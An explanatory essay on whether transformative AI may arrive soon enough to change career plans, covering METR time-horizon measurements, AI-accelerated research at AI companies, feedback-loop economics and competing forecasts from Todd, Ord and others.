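# Career planning when transformative AI may arrive soon

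## The argument and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation dramatically, for example by making half of all people permanently unemployable or by doubling the rate of technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive. Some people who think it could come within a few years conclude that they should soon do whatever they hope to do in their working years, because long training may never prove worthwhile. This argument matters to students choosing a degree, professionals thinking of retraining, and people who want to spend their careers reducing the dangers of AI. Much of the discussion takes place among effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money, and many of the terms come from them.

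The length of an average career is often given as 80,000 hours. Benjamin Todd's 2026 book, *80,000 Hours*, bases this figure on working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours, which Todd cofounded and which has researched careers for over fifteen years, is named after it.

When Todd appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast in May 2026, the host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, told him that some people wanted to retitle the book "8,000 Hours", which is four years of work at 2,000 hours a year. A joke post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Should 80,000 Hours rebrand to 10,000 Hours max*, describes an imagined countdown clock on the organisation's homepage and a career guide that would get shorter every quarter until it fit on a single page by 2028. The post's arithmetic is a little loose. It assumes that transformative AI could arrive in 5 to 15 years, which would leave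 10,000 to 30,000 hours, but it gives the range as 10,000 to 15,000. The jokes are based on a real oddity in the organisation's advice. 80,000 Hours steers people towards careers in AI safety because powerful AI may come soon, and if it does, those careers will be short. Todd's reply to the suggested title was that a crucial few years make the choice of career matter more than ever.

### The argument in steps

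Without the jokes, it runs like this:

1. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years.
2. After it arrives, a person's further work is worth much less.
3. Most careers spend their early years in training and pay off late.
4. So people should shorten their training and act sooner.

The claim about arrival is a forecast. It fails if AI progress slows down, or if progress continues but the world takes decades to change in response. The forecast shifts from month to month with new evidence. In November 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), the research organisation METR reported that the AI company Anthropic had made about two years' worth of progress in one year, with human researchers still in control. Findings like that make an early arrival more likely but don't establish a date.

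The claim that later work will be worth much less is an economic one, and it could be false even if the forecast is right. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd argued that when AI takes over part of a job, pay and employment in that job often rise, and that they fall only when AI can do nearly all of it. If he is right, some people's best-paid years could come just before AI becomes able to do everything, or even a while after.

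The claim about training is mostly arithmetic. Suppose a 40-year career begins with six years of study. If AI makes further work worthless at the end of year ten, the student has had four productive years out of a planned 34, while someone who started work at once has had ten out of 40. If this happens at the end of year thirty instead, the student has had 24 productive years and the other worker 30, and a fairly modest gain from the training would make up the difference. Study is only one example of slow work. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher Toby Ord also lists founding a research field, writing a book and rising through the ranks of a large organisation or government.

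Those sums take the date as known, but the argument's premise is only that AI "may" arrive early, which could mean a 5% chance or a 90% chance. The conclusion that people should hurry depends on that probability, which the premises do not give. Ord works through the case of a book, which he thinks needs about five years from first plan to real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the project keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. A good enough book is still worth writing at that discount. For someone who put the chance at four in five, the book would keep only 20% of its value, and they should probably do something else.

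They also omit that shortening one's training helps only if there is useful work to do without it. A student who leaves college in her first year to work on AI has only a first-year student's skills when she leaves. Todd told Qureshi that someone starting college now might not have graduated by 2029, and so would find it hard to do anything about an AI that arrived that year. Such a student may be able to do much only if transformative AI arrives later.

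### Timelines, career capital, leverage and neglectedness

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. It is most useful when it gives a probability for each year, just as an hourly rain forecast is more useful for planning a picnic than a single prediction of rain at four o'clock. The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. Ord, drawing on the policy researcher Helen Toner, recalls in his Forethought essay that before ChatGPT a short timeline meant roughly 10 to 20 years. Many people who now hold long timelines expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, so readers of older career advice have to allow for the change in meaning.

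Career capital is the skills, credentials, connections, reputation and savings that make a person more effective later. A young cook builds it by taking a badly paid job in a famous kitchen, where she learns the work, gets a reference and meets the suppliers she will need when she opens her own restaurant. Accepting low pay for these benefits is a bad deal if the restaurant trade closes down before she opens.

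Leverage is how much difference a given amount of a person's work makes if AI arrives at a given date. An hour spent lobbying the parish council does more before the vote than after it, and more if the council's treasurer does the lobbying than if a newcomer does. With AI, timing and the person's position can favor different dates. Some people hold that the world would be least prepared for an early arrival, so work aimed at that case matters most. But a person's position usually improves with time. Todd guessed that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a fresh graduate, and Qureshi (2026), in a summary of the interview, uses nearly the same comparison to explain why people at different stages should not all bet on the earliest date.

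Neglectedness is how few people and resources a problem has. The third person to start bailing out a leaking boat matters more than the thirtieth. Replying to a sceptical reader of his post *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, Nikola Jurković granted that a near date for AGI may leave less room to change the outcome. But he said it also makes the problem more neglected, since each newcomer adds a larger share to the total effort. In his Forethought essay, Ord treats neglectedness as an extra multiplier on direct work in AI safety and governance done now, and says that in some cases it outweighs the chance that slower work will come too late. So a person could accept Ord's 80% figure for the book and still decide against writing it.

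### Why "AGI by 2030" and "transformative AI by 2030" are different claims

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks, like a temp who could do any desk job in town about as well as the regular staff. AGI is defined by its abilities, while transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, such as leaving half the adults in that town permanently unable to find paid work. AGI might exist for some time before it had such an effect, because employers would first have to adopt it, reorganise around it and get permission to use it.

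Forecasters do not agree on the ability either. Some of the definitions in use:

- Jurković, in *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, means a system that can perform 95% of the remote labour that existed in 2022.
- Anthropic's term is "powerful AI". Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* quotes the company's standard, which includes intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines.
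- A large survey of AI researchers, which Ord discusses, asked when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Every task" takes in plumbing and nursing, which a test of remote labour leaves out.
- *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) tracks an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder". It arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A company could reach that point and keep every engineer, since the definition only compares two losses.

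A forecast for one of these dates is little help in planning a career unless the reader knows which date it is. For example, a reply to *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development*, a student's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that an AI could meet the tests in a popular question on the forecasting site Metaculus and still be unable to replace a plumber or a middle manager. Those tests include passing for human in conversation, completing fairly short coding tasks and assembling a complicated model car.

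Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see it clearly from the valley and plan for it, but once they are in the mist they cannot agree on when they entered. In his Forethought essay, he notes that a February 2026 article in *Nature* argued that the best existing systems already count as AGI. He would set the bar higher, but he grants that this is debatable. If the article was right, teachers and electricians kept working after AGI arrived.

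Jurković thinks definitions matter little because he expects almost every version of AGI to arrive soon after AI systems can do the research that produces better AI systems, unless there is a catastrophe or a coordinated slowdown. On that view, AGI and transformative AI might arrive only months apart, which is too small a gap to affect a decision such as whether to start a doctorate. But this is a further forecast about the speed of change after AI can do that research, and someone who expects slow adoption will reject it. Transformative AI could also come before AGI. AI that doubled the pace of technological progress but still did some ordinary office jobs very badly would be transformative without being AGI.

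Ord proposes that the milestone that matters for planning is the one before which people would want their plans to produce results, because plans that mature afterwards are likely to face serious disruption. This is why he defines transformative AI by its effects. The relevant milestone can also depend on a person's job. In the scenario that Jurković sketches, human researchers can contribute nothing more to the technical work on AI by the end of 2028, which is the date that matters for a safety researcher but may not be for a nurse.

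### Doing good and making a living

The argument comes in two versions, and writers often shift between them. The altruistic version concerns how much a person can do to make the arrival of AI go well. In this version, later work loses its value because the outcome is settled by then, or because AI systems do whatever research remains. Jurković writes that the only things that matter are those that must happen before AGI, and that "AGI can do the rest". He advises people to "speedrun everything", meaning that anyone who plans to do one thing in order to do another later should consider trying the later thing now. For instance, someone who plans to spend a year at an unimportant company for the credential might apply to the leading AI company straight away. He wrote this when he expected AGI in three years, and an edit of November 2026 puts his median back at about the end of 2027, if nobody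 deliberately slows things down.

The self-interested version of the argument concerns earnings, security and how to spend one's years. In this version, later work loses its value because nobody will pay much for it. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour makes people less important relative to other inputs to production, including factories and data centres. A natural response is to earn and save while wages hold up. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI*, Todd (2024) recommended building large savings as a buffer against falling wages and bringing forward steps that depend on timing, such as a promotion or a move to another country. The show notes to Future of Life Institute's *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)* list similar preparations, including saving, investing, networks, skills, resilience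 and citizenship.

Yet the same premise can support spending. *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* argues that as goods become abundant people will run short of time before money, that the sum needed to satisfy an average person may fall, and that most people's preferences favour spending more on experiences now. A collapse in wages also need not leave anyone poor. Rodriguez and Cox describe a scenario, not a forecast, in which only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37 and a citizens' dividend more than covers everyone's material needs. Someone who fears for their livelihood is therefore guessing about politics as well as technology.

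The two versions can give the same person different advice. *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development* is by a student who was due to finish a computer science degree in 2028, feared a brutal job market on graduating, and was thinking of dropping out or changing subject. The student also wanted to help with AI safety but could not have a doctorate before 2031. If the student's only concern were helping others, Jurković's advice would apply, which is to skip the doctorate and look for safety work now. This holds even if AI will take over that work early, because all its value lies in the years before that happens. If the only concern were earning a living, early automation would be a reason to look for other work, perhaps work that needs hands or a human presence, and finishing the degree would provide some insurance in case AI arrives late.

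Qureshi raised much the same conflict with Todd in the 80,000 Hours interview. Todd thought it was milder than it looks, at least for the next few years, because the skills closest to AI are becoming more valuable and so serve both purposes. In the longer term he saw a difference: someone who mainly wants to help cares about the transition itself and can rest once it is over, while someone planning for their own security has to think about what they will live on afterwards. He still doubted that it was worth looking for a job that will exist in 40 years, because by then there will have been either a catastrophe or, most likely, enough wealth for everyone. That wealth would provide security only if it were widely shared.

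The conflict is harder to reconcile when it comes to money. Todd says that people who think AI is the most pressing problem should donate to efforts to address it, and that money can do a lot, especially in these few years. A passage in *How much money should we be saving for retirement*, another discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that donating may be the most altruistic choice, but suggests keeping some money invested in AI and chip companies in case money still matters after AGI. The student could donate her first spare thousand pounds or invest it, but she can't do both with the same money.

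## Forecasts that put transformative AI within a few years

How much time that student has depends on when transformative AI arrives, and the case for an early date usually starts with measurements of what AI can do already. The best known of these is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. METR produces it by paying professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averaging the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed. One way to write the curve is:

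P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For example, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives 4 hours as the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. If its 50% horizon is 16 hours, then k is 1, and its chance of success on a 64-hour task is about 20%. All these times are how long a person would need, and AI agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

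### How fast horizons grow

In January 2026, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 3.5 minutes. It put GPT-5, from August 2025, at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and raised the possibility that growth had sped up since 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR still gets 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days if it counts only from 2023 and 89 days if only from 2024. Someone planning a career can therefore assume a doubling every three months or every seven, depending on which years they think are the better guide to the next few.

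The choice of tasks also affects these estimates. When METR went from 170 tasks to 228 and changed its testing software, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

Suppose the longest horizon in March 2026 was 16 hours, the most that METR thought its tasks could reliably measure that spring. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so a working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16. If the horizon doubles every four months, slightly faster than METR's rate since 2023, it would reach a working month in about May 2027. If it doubles every seven months, it would get there in about March 2028. A full working year is seven doublings from 16 hours, so the horizon would reach it in about July 2028 at the faster rate and April 2030 at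 the slower one.

The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would take five doublings, or 20 months, to grow from 5.3 hours to a working month, but about five months to grow from 66 hours.

In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours. She doesn't take that figure literally, because METR has few very long tasks and the model could do most of the tasks METR had, but she concluded that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. People who expect an early date can fairly point out that some careful forecasters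 have recently underestimated the pace of progress.

### What a month-long horizon would mean

An AI with a horizon of one working month would not be able to do a month of somebody's job, partly because it would fail half the time on tasks of that length. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on about a third, and got mixed results on the rest. An office that gave its month-end accounts to such a system would still need an accountant to check whether they were right.

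The tasks are also tidier than most work, since each comes with full instructions and a result that a computer can mark. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner. In follow-up work, METR found that performance drops substantially when the result is judged as a whole, as a manager would judge it, instead of by an automatic test. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid tasks, so a paralegal or a nurse may learn little about their own job from AI's progress in software.

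The 228 tasks also include only 31 that take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. The times for the other 26 are estimates. Extending the trend line to tasks that take a working month therefore goes well beyond the tasks that anyone has timed.

Equal multiples of task length may not be equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It found that difficulty is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Several models passed through the easier range in 2024, which is some reason to doubt that the 89-day doubling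 time is a good predictor of future progress.

METR has since tried to fill some of these gaps. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, presents new capability results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for the case for early dates because researchers spend much of their time deciding what is worth testing, and nobody can score those decisions automatically.

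A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a similar rate of progress. It comes from the research organisation Epoch AI and combines results from many benchmarks into one score. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch's estimate, and 16.4 points a year since August 2025 by OpenAI's internal version of the index. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4. Both are close to the four-month rate, but this is fairly weak support for it, since the rule comes from models that METR had already tested.

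Naam also reports Todd's estimate, based on Anthropic's version of the index, that the strongest available models can now do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. If that means 50% success, the estimate fits doubling every seven months better than doubling every four. Starting from a 16-hour horizon in March 2026, the slower rate gives about 35 hours by November and the faster one gives 64. Naam doubts that any of this applies to real work, where he estimates that the 80% horizon is a matter of minutes.

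### AI that does AI research

The extrapolations described so far assume steady exponential growth, but many people who forecast early dates expect growth to speed up once AI systems take over AI research.

Todd said in the 80,000 Hours interview that once an AI agent can do AI research, a company can run many copies of it on the chips it already owns. He thinks each large company might run the equivalent of 10 million researchers, which would enlarge the AI research workforce about a thousandfold. The copies would look for better algorithms, which would make the next models more capable and reduce the computing power they need. The company could then run more and better researchers on the same chips to develop the model after that. Progress would speed up by less than a thousandfold because the researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. Todd cited an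 estimate by Forethought that five years of AI progress in one year is quite plausible.

Five years of progress at one doubling every seven months is about 8.6 doublings. If that progress happened within twelve months, a 16-hour time horizon would grow to about 6,000 hours, or three years of a person's full-time work. A student who started a one-year master's degree at the beginning of that year would graduate into a different labour market.

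Whether the process keeps going or dies down depends on how much each round of research improves AI algorithms. If doubling the research effort makes algorithms 2.2 times as efficient, the same chips can run 2.2 times as many AI researchers, so the next round starts with a larger increase in research effort and progress explodes. If doubling the effort makes algorithms only 1.5 times as efficient, each round adds less than the one before, and the result is a one-off jump. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* says that doubling research effort may have historically more than doubled algorithmic efficiency. The article also describes slower loops, in which AI earns money that pays for more chip factories or helps design better chips.

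The companies have begun to publish figures on their progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

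The iXBT article on OpenAI's update says that the agents' daily working time per researcher rose from half an eight-hour day to 5.7 eight-hour days. It also says that staff still credited people with most of the key ideas behind the company's recent models. One researcher thought he was better than the agents at choosing which ideas deserved attention, but wasn't at all sure how long this would last.

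OpenAI's figures come from its own estimates, and the company warns that staff may have delegated different tasks as the models improved. The figures also imply a much shorter horizon than METR's tests do. An agent that completes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, even though OpenAI's figure dates from October, seven months after the 16-hour starting point used above. The gap is roughly what one would expect given METR's warnings about tidy tasks and inexperienced workers.

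For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models on its version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years' worth of progress in one. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration.

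In the same investigation, employees who used Anthropic's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. If research depended only on staff effort and the employees were right, progress should have sped up by far more than two times. The employees may overrate the help they get, or the supply of chips for experiments may now limit progress. A chip shortage would weaken the feedback loop, because adding more AI researchers would not relieve the shortage.

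In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR reported seeing no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it said it was not confident of this, and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Outsiders can do little to resolve the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

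thezvi was not surprised by the result, but others were. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A doubling of the pace with people still in charge is a long way short of five years in one, and it doesn't show that the longer loop will close. It does make the first steps of the loop an observation, though a disputed one, where a year or two ago they were mostly theory.

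### Why the present growth can't last

Todd has another argument for an early date, which does not depend on automated research. In the 80,000 Hours article on why AGI could be here soon, which uses evidence up to the end of 2024, he attributes much of the recent progress to two trends: the computing power that companies use to train AI has grown about fourfold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together these amount to a twelvefold increase a year, or more than 20,000-fold over four years.

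Growth like this soon becomes very expensive. Todd says that chips have roughly doubled in efficiency every two years, or about 1.4 times a year. If the rest of a fourfold yearly increase comes from buying more chips, spending has to grow about 2.8 times a year. A company spending $1 billion a year on training would need to spend about $64 billion a year four years later, and about $512 billion two years after that. Keeping up the pace also takes an ever larger research workforce, and only so many people have the ability and training. Todd expects these limits to take effect between about 2028 and 2032, so, to a first approximation, either AGI arrives by about 2030 or progress slows significantly.

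So far, revenue has helped pay for the growth in computing power. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Todd said that when the leading companies earn five times as much, they can spend five times as much on chips. Because the chips are also better, this gives them about ten times the computing power, which has lately brought in about ten times the revenue. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for three years, then at an annualised rate of 80 times in the first quarter of 2026, from a base of about $10 billion.

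Todd thinks that extending this growth for three years implies something like AGI in three or four years. Three more years of tenfold growth would turn $10 billion into $10 trillion, roughly a third of US GDP. It is hard to see how a company could earn that unless its AI did a large share of the world's work. One could just as well conclude that the growth will stop first. Todd acknowledges the standard joke about extrapolation, that a baby who kept growing at its first-year rate would soon be ten feet tall. He replies that the curve will clearly flatten eventually, but nobody knows at what level.

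The argument from inputs is that either AGI arrives or progress slows, but it doesn't include odds for either outcome. Someone could accept the argument and still think a slowdown far more likely than AGI. Progress would also continue during a slowdown. Automated research could relieve the shortage of researchers, though the shortage of chips would remain.

If progress toward AGI depends on growth in inputs, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is unusually high until about 2032 and falls after that. A student who finishes a long degree in 2033, with AGI still not here, should then expect a longer wait for it than she would have in 2026.

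### Who forecasts what

The forecasts below all fall within a few years, but they are for different things. Todd reported Clark's forecast in his interview with 80,000 Hours, The Indian Express reported OpenAI's, and Ord's essay for Forethought quotes the others.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | AI does AI research and development by itself | 60% chance by the end of 2028 |
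| OpenAI | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028, as a target |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | "Most likely" 2026–27, as of January 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | AI comparable to a new country of highly intelligent people | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030, as of February 2025 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median of 2030, within a very wide range |

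Clark's and OpenAI's dates are for AI that can do AI research, so estimating when transformative AI would arrive means adding the time that the feedback loop and the world's response to it would take. Amodei's second milestone is closer to this report's meaning of transformative AI, because he expected it to have profound economic, social and security effects.

OpenAI's date is also a target, which a company may set to motivate its staff as much as to inform the public. The deadline for Amodei's earlier forecast is the end of 2027. In February 2026, several people with what Todd considered the best forecasting records told him there could be a 10% chance of automated AI research that same year. If it doesn't happen, that would be almost no evidence about whether the forecasters were right. More recently, in a chart that thezvi reproduces, Todd extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and projected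 that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress then becomes extremely fast. The scenario was meant to illustrate an early arrival, and Kokotajlo's own median was already later than 2027 when it was being written. People now compare actual progress with the scenario and reach different conclusions. thezvi thinks that the doubling METR found at Anthropic puts the world several months ahead of it. Naam notes that it forecast AI doing tasks that take people months by now, and over a year by the end of 2027. Todd estimates that AI can do tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours, or about one working week. So AI may be ahead of the scenario in speeding up research but well behind it in the length of the tasks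 it can do.

Staff at the AI companies use models that the public hasn't seen, so they know things that other forecasters don't. The speedup that METR measured depends partly on those models. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, said in a reply to METR's report that outsiders find it hard to get a strong sense of how fast the research is going because most of it happens inside these companies. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, and defended the redactions because the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes the reply in full.

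But the same people gain when others believe that powerful AI is close. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when METR did its review, and Newsroom America describes the sale that followed as a blockbuster. An investor who expects AI to do most office work by 2030 will pay more for those shares than one who expects it in 2050. People who think AGI is decades away are also less likely to take a job at such a company, so even honest staff would probably lean towards early dates.

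Money doesn't explain everything AI company leaders say. In September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, which would be strange if his forecasts were only a sales pitch. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Donald Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed. If the companies do slow down, the dates they forecast will slip, and forecasts that extrapolate from past trends don't account for that.

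It seems sensible to trust insiders more about what their models can do today than about when those models will transform the economy. They can observe what the models do, but the timing depends on employers, voters and chip factories, which they know no better than anyone else. Todd found that people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind held similar views to Clark's, but this agreement adds less evidence than it might seem to, because they are watching the same trends and often talking to each other about them.

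## Reasons to expect a later date, and how uncertain the date is

Data from inside the AI companies also provide some of the best evidence for a later date. Naam's *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* examines OpenAI's data on its own research work in the first seven months of 2026. The company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and Naam puts their 80% horizon (the length of task they complete 80% of the time) at roughly 15 minutes. When he instead estimates the horizon of one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, from its benchmark scores, he gets about four hours.

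Four hours is 16 times 15 minutes, or four doublings. If both horizons double every four months, AI will reach any given level on real research 16 months after reaching it on benchmarks. If they double every seven months, the lag is 28 months. Either lag would give a student time for a master's degree but probably not for a doctorate. In his later post, though, Naam argues that the gap is widening. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, adding a fixed number of months to the benchmark trend won't correct it.

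Naam grants that the two sets of tasks differ, and OpenAI's success rates also depend on which jobs its staff delegate. The success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October, so AI is getting better at real work too. AI can also speed up research without finishing tasks alone. Naam cites a chart from Anthropic in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

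METR had similar doubts about its own finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate real gains, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, making the later pace look more impressive. METR also gave very little weight to employees' claim of twelvefold productivity, which came from informal Slack polls. It estimates a speedup of between 1.3 and 3 times. At 1.3, a year's work at Anthropic yields about 16 months of progress at the old rate.

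### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

A doubling of the pace could still be a one-off gain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked how strong the loop would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In the simplest version of their model, the answer depends on one sum:

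E = a + b × c

Here a is how strongly existing algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements, b is how strongly discovery responds to more capable AI, and c is how strongly AI's capabilities respond to better algorithms. Each is an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another. Growth speeds up if E is above 1 and dies down if it is below 1. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, a is well below 1 because ideas get harder to find, so steady progress has required ever more research effort. For growth to speed up, b × c would have to make up the difference.

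On the Epoch Capabilities Index, this means that one more point of capability must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. A gain of one point then leads to roughly another 0.6 of a point (9 divided by 15), which leads to another 0.36, and so on. The series, including the first point, adds up to 2.5 points. At 15%, each point would lead to another full point, so the gains would not shrink.

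On these figures the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but it would only need to be about 1.7 times as strong, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger. Naam, writing in the same month, thought it would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong. Engineers may also overestimate how much AI helps them, in which case even 9% is too high. The sceptics agree that the loop can't yet sustain itself, but they disagree widely about how close it is.

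METR's report came out two months later and does not settle this. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a model that progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop, and that such a loop can begin before anyone can see an acceleration. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord adds a condition missing from earlier models. Growth can run away towards infinity only if the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. A company that needs three months to train each new model would not meet that condition, however capable the model. Its growth could still be faster than exponential, which would be fast enough to disrupt a career plan.

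The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI has recently mastered, because researchers can check many of the answers and give the models thousands of rounds of practice. He also expects an automated researcher, working around the clock at ten times a person's speed, to do about 50 times as much work in a week. But if automated researchers all share the same chips, they can't run 50 times as many experiments.

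Many people who doubt an explosion still expect AI to change most work. Naam expects very rapid progress compared with other technologies, and Noahpinion argues that if AI keeps improving steadily at its present rate, it would become superhuman in most domains within fairly few years. Their doubts about the loop are a strong reason to doubt a date of 2027 or 2028, but a much weaker reason to doubt 2040.

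### Language models may be the wrong route

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. If he is right, forecasters are extrapolating progress towards something other than AGI, and AGI may not arrive until somebody finds another method.

Naam notes that even the most powerful models need far more training data than people do, struggle to learn reliably from experience, and fail in surprising ways on tasks that people find easy. Todd said in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that AI still couldn't play Pokémon better than most children. Of these limitations, difficulty learning from experience may matter most for employment. A new clerk spends the first few months finding out which customers pay late and which forms the manager never reads. An AI that couldn't learn such things would always know as little about the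 workplace as a new hire, however capable it was otherwise.

But past criticism of this kind has become outdated. LeCun pointed out in 2019 that GPT-2, an early language model, could not reason or show common sense, and later models overcame many of its limitations within a couple of years. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, that he had produced with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT completed independent technical checks a week later and the proof passed all the main ones, although the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet recognised the problem as solved. The proof was originally over 17 million lines of computer-checkable reasoning, and Zvi says in *AI #196* that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

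After that result, it is hard to maintain that language models can't reason. But it has little bearing on whether AI can learn a job by doing it, because a computer can check a proof line by line and nobody can check a hiring decision that way. Shane Legg, a cofounder of Google DeepMind, raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% as results like these came in. Patel is still waiting for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person does in any white-collar role, and Forethought published his median estimate for its arrival as 2032. LeCun himself has said he expects AGI in several years, so someone can reject the current approach to AI without expecting AGI to arrive late.

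### Chips, power and money

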